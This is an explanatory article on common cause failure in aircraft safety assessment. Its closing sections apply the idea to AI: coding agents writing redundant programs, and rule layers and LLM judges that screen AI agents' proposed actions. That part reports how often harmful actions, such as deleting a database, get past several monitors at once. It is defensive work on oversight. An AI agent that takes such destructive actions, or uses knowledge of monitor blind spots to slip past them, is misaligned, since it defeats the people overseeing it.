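# Common cause analysis: checking that supposedly independent safeguards share no cause of failure

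## Why can backups fail together?

Common cause analysis is the part of aircraft safety assessment that checks whether failures that engineers treated as independent could have a single cause. If losing a function could destroy an airliner, designers provide two or three ways to perform it and count on at least one of them surviving. In the 1989 crash of United Airlines Flight 232, a single event disabled every backup.

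The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 with 296 people aboard, was cruising on 19 July when the front fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. A fatigue crack had been growing from a flaw in the titanium disk for most of its life. Debris tore through the tail. The flight engineer saw that hydraulic pressure and fluid quantity had fallen to zero, and the pilots found that the controls no longer moved the aircraft. They steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed, but the aircraft broke up on landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) counts 111 deaths. Another passenger died of his injuries 31 days later.

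The DC-10 had no manual means of moving its control surfaces. It relied on three hydraulic systems, designed so that any one of them could give the pilots full control. Each drew its power from a different engine, and the designers ran the pipes apart: system 1 down the left side of the fuselage, system 3 down the right, and system 2 out from the tail engine. They also kept system 3's pipes out of part of the tail to reduce their exposure to fragments from that engine. McDonnell Douglas showed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the design met a rule that no single engine failure may endanger the aircraft.

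All three systems still had to reach the tail, because all three moved surfaces there. Debris carried away a section of the right horizontal stabilizer containing system 1 pipes and cut system 3's pressure line further inboard on the same stabilizer, leaving a gap of about 2.5 inches. Hoses from a system 2 pump fell to the ground near Alta, Iowa, along with parts of the engine. NTSB investigators found traces of titanium alloy on the damaged lines of systems 1 and 3, and the only titanium parts to come loose in flight were from the tail engine's fan.

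### When multiplication is valid

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers on showing that aircraft systems are safe, defines redundancy as having "more than one independent means" of performing a function. The calculation of how much a backup helps depends on that independence.

Engineers usually make that calculation with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event at the top and works down to the component failures that could produce it. The analyst joins failures with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough to cause the event above, and with an AND gate if all of them must happen. On a fault tree for the DC-10, "loss of all hydraulic power" would sit above an AND gate, with the loss of each of the three systems beneath it.

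For two failures A and B, the probability at an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are independent, the failure of A doesn't affect B, so P(B given A) equals P(B) and the analyst can multiply P(A) by P(B) to get the probability that both fail. If they are not independent, P(B given A) may be far larger than P(B), and the product is then too small.

Take two channels, each able to do the job alone and each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) of failing on a one-hour flight. If they are independent, the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β. There are now two routes to total loss:

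- the shared cause, with probability β × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶
- two separate failures, with probability ((1 − β) × 10⁻⁵)², or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹

The total is about 10⁻⁶. That is ten thousand times the figure for independent channels, and a thousand times the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that regulators expect of catastrophic failures. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so making the channels better in other respects would achieve very little. A third channel of the same kind would achieve little either, if the shared cause disables that one too:

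| Share of failures from the shared cause (β) | Loss of both of two channels | Loss of all of three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

To get down to about 10⁻⁹, the designers of this system would have to limit failures with a shared cause to roughly one in every ten thousand failures.

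The 10% is only an illustration, but service records show the same effect. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), course notes from a safety consultancy, gives figures for the three-channel electrical generating system of an unnamed airliner. Each channel failed on about 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ of flights, so if the failures were independent, all three would fail on about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of flights. In service, all three failed several hundred times as often. By the beta-factor calculation, a shared cause behind less than 0.1% of each channel's failures would be enough to explain the difference.

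The notes don't include the number of events behind the comparison, and shared causes may not explain the whole gap. Simple multiplication also assumes that there are no hidden faults, but some go undetected until the next maintenance check and leave a channel out of action for many flights. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates still consider dependence between channels the main reason for the gap, and they show a significant gap for hydraulic systems too.

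### Kinds of dependent failure

In a common cause failure, one event, condition or mistake causes two or more elements that were assumed independent to fail. On Flight 232, the event was the burst disk. In the NASA podcast *Common Cause Failure in Critical Avionics Systems*, Hodson sorts these causes into common hardware, physical space, software and external resources. A power supply that feeds two computers is an external resource, and a fire that reaches both computers falls under physical space.

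In a common mode failure, elements fail in the same way from a shared cause, often because they share a design, a component or a process. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe a test flight on which the stall recovery system, which pushes the control column forward to prevent a stall, operated just after take-off. The system had two channels, each with a microswitch to detect whether the slats on the front of the wing were extended. Someone had set both switches wrongly, so both channels behaved as though the slats were retracted, and the second channel gave no protection against the error in the first.

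Age can have a similar effect. In another of the consultancy's examples, a component fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour when new and 5 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 hours. If two channels enter service together, both reach the higher rate at the same time, and the probability of losing both in an hour rises from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 25 × 10⁻⁸, more than six times as high. An analyst who used only the rate for new components would miss this increase.

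In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes the next. For example, when one of several generators sharing a load drops out, the others must carry more, and electrical components tend to fail more often under a heavier load. If two channels have failure rates λ₁ and λ₂, the usual estimate for losing both in a flight of t hours is λ₁λ₂t². If the extra load multiplies the survivor's failure rate by m, the estimate becomes mλ₁λ₂t². Designers can interrupt a cascade by giving each channel spare capacity, but this would not have protected the pipes on Flight 232. The consultancy counts cascades as a type of common cause failure, while the FAA tells manufacturers to account for cascading effects when they consider common causes.

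The FAA also distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a component from working as intended, and an error is a mistake by flight crew, maintenance staff or developers. An error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, a Certification Management Team paper by the aviation regulators of the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil, describes how a development error can lead to a failure. The error, a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, stays hidden in the certified product until particular conditions expose it and produce a fault in one item. The system may stop the fault from spreading, or the fault may grow into a failure that affects the whole aircraft.

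Suppose two flight computers run the same program, and the program mishandles one rare combination of speed and altitude readings. When that combination occurs, both computers give the same wrong output at the same moment, even though both are in perfect working order. The beta factor for this error is effectively one, and failure rates for the electronics don't measure it. An error that affects several elements otherwise considered independent is called a common mode error.

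### The rule against single failures

The central requirement for large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations, which has a European counterpart with the same number. It concerns catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA explains that any such condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure.

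"Extremely improbable" means a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The number goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators estimated the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the target equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

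Aircraft manufacturers must assume that any single element will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA allows a narrow exception if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure simply would not occur, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

The FAA defines a single failure as one failure, or several that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of one another, so the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. Two failures with a shared cause therefore count as one. A fault tree may show two channels as separate boxes under an AND gate, but if both depend on one power supply, losing that supply is a single failure and the design breaks the rule, however reliable the supply is. The two channels in the worked example would not comply, both because their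 combined probability of failure is too high and because one cause can disable them both.

This part of 25.1309 does not cover engine disk bursts like the one on Flight 232, which are addressed in a separate section, 25.903(d)(1). The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised safety criteria dating from 1970, covers hidden faults more fully. It requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures where either could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

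### Common cause analysis in the safety assessment

A safety assessment begins with a hazard assessment, in which engineers list how each function could fail and how severe the effects would be. In the preliminary safety assessment, they examine the proposed design, often with fault trees, and record its independence principles, which are written statements that two named elements must not fail from one cause. They then test those statements through common cause analysis, which includes zonal safety analysis, particular risks analysis and common mode analysis. Where a statement does not hold, the engineers change the design or justify any shared cause that remains. The final safety assessment shows that the finished aircraft meets its requirements.

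The engineering standards body SAE International set out this process in ARP4761, a guideline issued in December 1996 that grouped the three analyses under the name "common cause analysis". Manufacturers do not have to follow it, but the FAA accepts its methods, when correctly applied, as a valid way to show compliance with 25.1309(b). SAE published the revised edition, ARP4761A, on 20 December 2023 as *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). According to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide from the software vendor Jama Software, the revision adds preliminary and final assessments of the whole aircraft, safety analysis based on system models, a formal method for tracing cascading effects, and an appendix on deciding how rigorously each function and item must be developed.

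The revision keeps the three analyses. DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*, a consultancy's account of the changes, lists them individually beside the new methods. Public accounts of the revision do not establish whether the umbrella term "common cause analysis" remains a formal heading, and SAE International does not use it in its public summary of ARP4761A. The words "common cause" are still in use, however. The Certification Management Team, which used ARP4761A as a foundation for its work, places zonal, particular risk and common mode concerns under that label in a diagram. It also notes that the industry guidelines use "common cause error" where the regulators prefer "common mode error".

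## How do aircraft engineers search for shared causes?

Engineers draw fault trees from system schematics, which leave out most of what could defeat independence: where each part sits, what could strike it, who made it and what specification the maker used. Common cause analysis adds this information. Engineers examine the aircraft one compartment at a time in zonal safety analysis, one event at a time in particular risks analysis, and one independence principle at a time in common mode analysis. They start early and repeat the work as the design develops, because moving a pipe in a computer model costs far less than moving it in a finished aircraft.

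### Zonal safety analysis

Equipment can harm its neighbours just by being near them, or because someone installs or maintains it wrongly. Engineers search for such cases using zonal safety analysis. They need drawings or a three-dimensional model, a division of the aircraft into zones such as the nose, wings and equipment bays, and a list of each zone's contents and how they can fail. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* advises starting as soon as designers consider the physical layout.

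Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014), in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis*, describe how the Swedish manufacturer Saab applies the method to military aircraft. In outline, the engineers:

1. write down the design and installation rules, such as how far apart redundant pipes must run
2. turn these rules, the likely maintenance mistakes and risks such as fire into a checklist
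3. list the equipment, wiring, pipes and possible contaminants in each zone, and look up incidents in the same zone of earlier aircraft
4. inspect the zone against the checklist, in a group that always includes a flight safety investigator
5. work out what each finding would do to the aircraft, then accept the installation or ask for a change and inspect again.

The output is a record of the findings for each zone, with a correction or a justification for each.

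Saab's engineers used to inspect the first aircraft built, where they struggled to see into crowded compartments. They now inspect a computer model of the aircraft and measure distances on it. In one design, they found pipes from redundant hydraulic systems running through the same clamp. In another case, batteries sat so close to fuel pipes and a fuel tank that overheating could have caused an explosion. Inspecting one zone at a time can miss problems, because two wires that must stay apart may run on either side of a thin wall between zones. Saab once treated the whole aircraft as a single zone to check for this.

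Some zonal hazards come from routine maintenance. In *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, written at the defence company QinetiQ, Jones and Wilson (2016) describe a large transport aircraft whose nose landing gear needed regular greasing. Grease squeezed out into a compartment that held liquid oxygen equipment, where an oxygen leak could have made the grease ignite spontaneously. The grease built up despite a notice to mechanics to keep the compartment clear of it.

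### Particular risks analysis

A particular risk is an event outside the systems under study that can damage several of them, sometimes across more than one zone. Engineers begin with a list of such events and the layout of the aircraft. *Common cause analysis of the air supply system of fuel cell-powered propulsion* (Kazula, 2024) lists bird strike, lightning, hail, icing, fire, burst air ducts and electromagnetic interference among the typical ones. For each event, the engineers work out which systems it could reach and how losing them together would affect the aircraft. They then change the design or show that the effect is acceptable.

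Kazula, of the German Aerospace Center, studied a proposed aircraft engine powered by hydrogen fuel cells. If a large bird strikes one engine's air inlet during take-off, the aircraft could lose that engine's thrust. Kazula rates this as minor and allows it a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Bird strikes on the inlets of all the engines could remove all thrust, and the limit for that is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A flock can hit every engine within seconds, so engineers can't show that a design meets the stricter limit by multiplying the single-engine probabilities.

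Full protection is sometimes impossible. The Certification Management Team gives several reasons: the airframe may lack room to separate the systems, a fragment from one engine may reach another engine in any practical layout, and moving a pipe away from one hazard may expose it to another. Flight 232's hydraulic systems were similarly hard to protect, since all three had to reach the tail. In such cases, the regulators expect manufacturers to take every practical precaution and justify the remaining risk.

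### Common mode analysis

Two parts at opposite ends of an aircraft can still fail together if both contain the same defect. In common mode analysis, engineers take each independence principle from the preliminary safety assessment and ask what the two elements it covers have in common. They also need a description of the design and information about how the manufacturer will develop and build it.

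ARP4761A provides a general table of possible shared sources, which the engineers adapt into a questionnaire for their project. They apply the questionnaire to every principle and record the possible effects and the protection against them. Saab's version covers power and other external supplies, technology and materials, software, connectors, location, wire routes, manufacturer and environment. For each principle, the engineers conclude either that it holds or that they have found a weakness they must correct or justify.

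Johansson and colleagues give an example from an electrical power system. The emergency battery could start automatically or by hand, and the fault tree placed the loss of both methods under an AND gate. The engineers therefore had to show that no single failure would disable both. They found no common software, and no fault in a control unit or air supply that would disable both methods, but two circuit breakers used the same technology and came from the same manufacturer. They accepted the AND gate anyway because the supplier had included manufacturing and technology faults in the breakers' failure rates, and those rates met the requirements.

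That justification is weak, because a low failure rate for each breaker doesn't show how often both will fail together. In other cases where components shared a manufacturer, Saab's engineers proposed a redesign or new purchasing procedures.

### What each analysis finds

Kazula applied all three analyses to the air supply of the fuel-cell engine. The zonal analysis showed that hot air or hydrogen could leak from around the compressor onto nearby electrical equipment and start a fire. An engineer looking only for outside events or identical parts could overlook this hazard, because the leak starts inside the system and the compressor and electrical equipment may share only their location.

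The particular risks analysis identified the bird strikes. The engines sit in different places, so inspecting each zone separately would not necessarily reveal that one flock could disable them all. The common mode analysis started from a requirement that the left and right air supplies be independent, and it identified faulty manufacture as a cause that could affect both. Separating the supplies or protecting them from birds would not help with faulty manufacture. The three searches overlap. Kazula's common mode table also includes bird strikes on both sides, and either a zonal or a particular risks analysis can identify a fluid leak. Engineers who miss a hazard in one search may catch it in another.

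### Four types of independence

The industry guidelines distinguish four types of independence, which protect against different causes:

| Type | What engineers separate | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The location and routing of equipment | Fire, leaks, debris and other local damage |
| Functional | What the functions do, and so their requirements | One mistaken requirement disabling both functions |
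| Item development | The design and implementation of hardware or software items | One design or coding mistake appearing in both items |
| Process | The people who develop something and those who check it | Mistakes escaping notice during development |

### Error minimization and error tolerance

Manufacturers complained that authorities in different countries judged common mode errors by different criteria, so specialists from the four authorities in the Certification Management Team met between February 2022 and April 2025 to agree on an approach. Their report distinguishes error minimization from error tolerance. Error minimization means developing the system with enough discipline, including reviews and tests, that few errors remain in the certified design. Error tolerance means that the design keeps a remaining error from having catastrophic effects.

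The authorities require both. Manufacturers can't test every state of a complex system, so the design also needs protection against mistakes that nobody has found.

Whether a difference between two computers protects against a mistake depends on where the mistake is. A compiler translates programmers' source code into instructions for a processor. If two computers use different compilers, a fault in one compiler need not affect the other computer. But if both compilers translate the same source code, a mistake in that code will reach both computers. Having two teams write separate source code protects against that mistake, but not against an error in the requirements that both teams follow. If the requirements set too high a maximum speed for extending the flaps, both teams could follow them without error, and both programs would allow the flaps to extend at a dangerous speed.

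For functional independence, the backup should behave differently from the main function, and preferably be simpler or use fewer sensors. Writing the same requirement as a diagram instead of text does not make the backup independent. The authorities also recommend placing protection high in the design where possible. For example, a monitor that checks the behaviour of the whole flight control system can catch errors from many sources, while a second compiler protects only against compiler errors. The monitor must not be vulnerable to the same error as the function it checks.

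### The flap example

To find where a design lacks tolerance, a manufacturer can draw a fault tree of errors instead of failures, without probabilities. The engineers start from a catastrophic condition, identify the combinations of errors that could cause it, and ask whether a single mistake could produce a whole combination. They have to choose the level of detail carefully. If they treat "flight control computing" as one box, they may not see that a function and its backup depend on the same thing. If they divide it into hundreds of tiny parts, each may look harmless, and they may overlook errors in how the parts interact.

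The authorities illustrate the method with an imaginary flap system. Flaps are wing panels that extend to give more lift at low speed. In the example, losing them without warning is catastrophic. The flap computer has two lanes, each with its own processor and software. The command lane orders the flaps to move and their brakes to release. The monitor lane must enable these actions, and it detects and reports faults. One independence principle is that the alerts must be independent of the function that moves the flaps.

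In one combination, a software error in the command lane prevents the brakes from releasing, and another in the monitor lane prevents that lane from reporting the fault. This combination passes because the two programs perform different functions, have different requirements, went through separate development processes, and run on separate processors. The engineers would still have to assess any tools or software libraries that the two programs share, as well as mistakes in the higher-level specification.

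Another combination involves only the monitor lane's processor. An error there stops the lane from enabling brake release, and an error there also disables the check for flaps that don't respond. The error tree shows these as two events that must both occur, but one mistake in the processor's design could cause both. The flaps would then stay where they were, and the crew would receive no warning. This combination fails the analysis, so the designers must change the architecture or add protection.

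A shared component can be acceptable. Both lanes use identical input and output chips, so an error in the chip's design could make both send the same wrong flap position to the flight controls. In the example, this is acceptable because the data carries a check code, which the flight controls would use to detect the corrupted value and switch to a safe default. The authorities say these verdicts show the kind of record they expect and do not set policy on what they will accept.

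### Judgement and residual exposure

The Certification Management Team calls the assessment of error tolerance "inherently subjective". Manufacturers must state which errors and effects a protection covers and which it doesn't, but the authorities do not want this coverage expressed as a number and set no definite pass mark. The authorities agreed on the rules and the method, but concluded that they could not fully harmonize their judgments of particular designs without becoming too prescriptive. Two regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same aircraft, which is one reason the authorities urge manufacturers to consult them early.

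They also accept that complex systems, such as electronic flight controls, may have some residual exposure. The manufacturer must record this exposure, explain which further protections it considered, and justify leaving them out. It may point to a component's long service history, extra testing, or a design simple enough to analyse and test completely. Action by the flight crew is rarely enough justification, because pilots may not have time to recognise and correct an unforeseen error. None of these arguments counts as error tolerance.

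Johansson and colleagues found both zonal and common mode analysis time-consuming, and some common mode findings conflicted with decisions by the company's economy department. Kazula cautions that common mode analysis can't guarantee finding every common failure mode.

### The Nimrod fire

Engineers can also find a hazard and then fail to deal with it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. The pipe was part of a duct in a bay beside a fuel tank, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Fuel near a hot surface is the kind of hazard that zonal analysis is meant to reveal.

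The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case, a documented argument that the Nimrod was safe to operate, supported by a zonal hazard analysis. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows that the analysts had listed the duct as hazard H73 but had not properly assessed it. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. H73 was later rated "Tolerable", which the inquiry judged to be wrong. The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, and preparing the safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise.

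Jones and Wilson turn the inquiry's criticisms into advice for later analyses. The people who inspect a zone should also assess its risks, and they should record its actual condition, including damage such as torn insulation. They should demand evidence for any claim that fire detection or suppression will contain a hazard, and be very cautious about applying generic failure rates to old aircraft. Jones and Wilson also warn that modifications can invalidate an earlier zonal analysis. Even an up-to-date analysis that follows ARP4761 may not be enough for a military operator, because it doesn't set out each hazard as a complete accident sequence with an assessed risk.

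### Accidents in which nothing fails

In 2014, Nancy Leveson of MIT and colleagues raised a more basic objection, arguing that many accidents in software-intensive aircraft come from unsafe interactions and flawed requirements while every component works as specified. In their alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts treat the crew, software and equipment as parts of a control system and look for commands that would be dangerous if given, withheld or mistimed.

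*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes such an accident. Software on an Airbus A320 was meant to prevent the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft, from deploying in flight. The software required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut, among other conditions, before it treated the aircraft as landed. On one landing, it kept the reversers locked for nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire.

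Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the ARP4761 process by applying STPA to the wheel brake system that ARP4761 uses as its worked example. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, they call the existing process limited for complex, software-intensive aircraft. Their MIT report, as quoted in the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concludes that STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) replied that reworking an example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from one case. Ladkin agreed that the industry needed something better than the traditional methods.

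The newer guidance addresses part of the objection. The Certification Management Team includes mistaken requirements among the errors that engineers must consider, and warns that in complex systems most errors may lie in the interactions between parts. It also says engineers should examine air/ground logic, the software that determines whether an aircraft has landed, as a separate function. The assessment would then cover the A320's landing logic.

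The method is still weaker on human factors and operations. The authorities limited their report to development errors, and the method starts from catastrophic failure conditions and the independence principles behind them. Engineers using it could miss a hazard in which pilots misunderstand a correct display and give a dangerous command, because this need not violate any independence principle.

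## Do differently built safeguards fail independently?

Aviation regulators accept separate development as protection against some common mode errors, but they do not ask manufacturers to quantify the benefit. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to measure it by counting how often separately written programs fail on the same input, and they have recently made similar counts for AI safeguards. Identical copies do not need this experiment because they all contain the same development errors.

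### Identical copies

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software ran in parallel to measure its orientation and movement. If the active unit failed, the rocket's main computer was supposed to switch to the backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the computer could not switch because the backup had stopped for the same reason in the previous data cycle, 72 milliseconds earlier.

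Engineers had reused the units' software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. One routine converted a value linked to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 reached a higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4 did, so the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The routine aligned the units on the launch pad and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold.

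The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and had protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory.

Each unit then reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any software exception. Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since a healthy backup can take over, but on this flight it switched off two units whose hardware was working. The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". The European Space Agency's response, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists the planned repairs, including turning off the alignment routine after lift-off and keeping the processor running when it detects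 a fault.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a more recent case, in which the three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in June 2020. The failure disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case of the problem, so even a long service history had not ruled it out.

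### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Its advocates assumed that these programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

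Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

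The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together on about two tests, but they failed together on 325.

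Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Because of this mistake, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of them among the 231. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity in the specification had caused any of the shared faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

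The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it fails. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

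A larger experiment could not have shown whether failures are independent at the rates that matter for aircraft. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests represented about twenty years of use. To observe events that occur once in a billion flight hours, researchers would need to run one machine for well over 100,000 years, or a vast number of machines at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

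### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Teams can work in complete isolation and still fail together if some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give the mathematics. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are picked at random, the probability that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

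P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the average failure rates gives (mean of θ)². This leaves out the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The result is therefore correct only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and that each program misses 1% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones:

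| Cases | Share of all cases | One program misses | Two programs both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the two programs' miss rates, 5.9% each, predicts that both miss 0.35% of cases, about a seventh of the true figure. More than 99% of the cases that both miss are hard ones. The error is larger with three programs. Multiplication predicts that all three miss 0.02% of cases, but the true figure is 1.25%.

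Taking a majority vote of three such programs reduces the error rate only slightly, from 5.9% of cases for one program to 5.0%. If the programs failed independently, the rate would be 1.0%. On any case that more than half of all programmers get wrong, a majority of three is more likely to be wrong than a single program.

No shared component causes these failures. Engineers might find no common supplier, tool or line of code in two such programs, yet the programs would still fail together far more often than we would expect from multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

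A different method can help if different cases are hard for it. Suppose a second program misses half of some other 10% of cases, which are easy for the first program, and 1% of the rest, including those that are hard for the first. Each program still misses 5.9% of cases overall, but both miss only 0.11%, which is less than if they failed independently. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can achieve this in principle. One way for designers to pursue it is functional independence, in which a backup does a different job from the main function.

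### Programs written by coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software, make it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original specification. They made 69 attempts, combining five agent tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

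On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

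Most of the faulty programs had the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one could contain them. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake fits "hard" better than "ambiguous", and a clearer specification might not have prevented it.

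Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting did little about shared mistakes, and the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures for a single program to 419 for a group.

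The experiment used one specification, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program. But Ghanem reports that another replication with coding agents in 2026 also found substantial common mode failure.

Language models may be growing more alike in the mistakes they make. Ghanem reports that in 2025 Goel and colleagues measured how often models agree on their mistakes, after allowing for agreement by chance. They found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, and argued that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models. More capable models may still jointly miss fewer cases, because each makes fewer mistakes. But as their errors overlap more, an engineer can rely less on multiplying their individual miss rates to estimate how often they all miss the same case.

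### Rules and AI judges

An AI agent can delete a company's database or publish a password with a single command, so developers often place several safeguards, or layers, between an agent's proposed action and its execution. Some layers are fixed rules, and others are LLM judges, language models that read a proposed action and decide whether to allow it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer misses.

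Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards missed the same actions in a set of 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rule layer had 174 text patterns and used no language model. The four language-model judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, about six actions (1.1%) would have gotten past both, but 29 (5.2%) did. The rule layer missed more than either model, 13.4%, but only seven actions (1.3%) got past both it and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing Opus with the rules instead of with Haiku therefore removed about three quarters of the joint misses.

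Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. The formula is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of their rates.

| | Haiku and Opus | Rule layer and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Individual miss rates | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
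| g | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| Joint miss rate | 29/560 = 0.0518 | 7/560 = 0.0125 |
| n | 2.96/2.25 = 1.32 | 4.38/2.13 = 2.06 |

Two independent layers score 2. Two equally accurate layers that miss exactly the same cases score 1, because the second adds nothing. The rule layer and Opus have different miss rates, so their lowest possible score is 1.06. The score mainly reflects how much the layers' misses overlap, so two poor layers can score 2 and still miss many cases.

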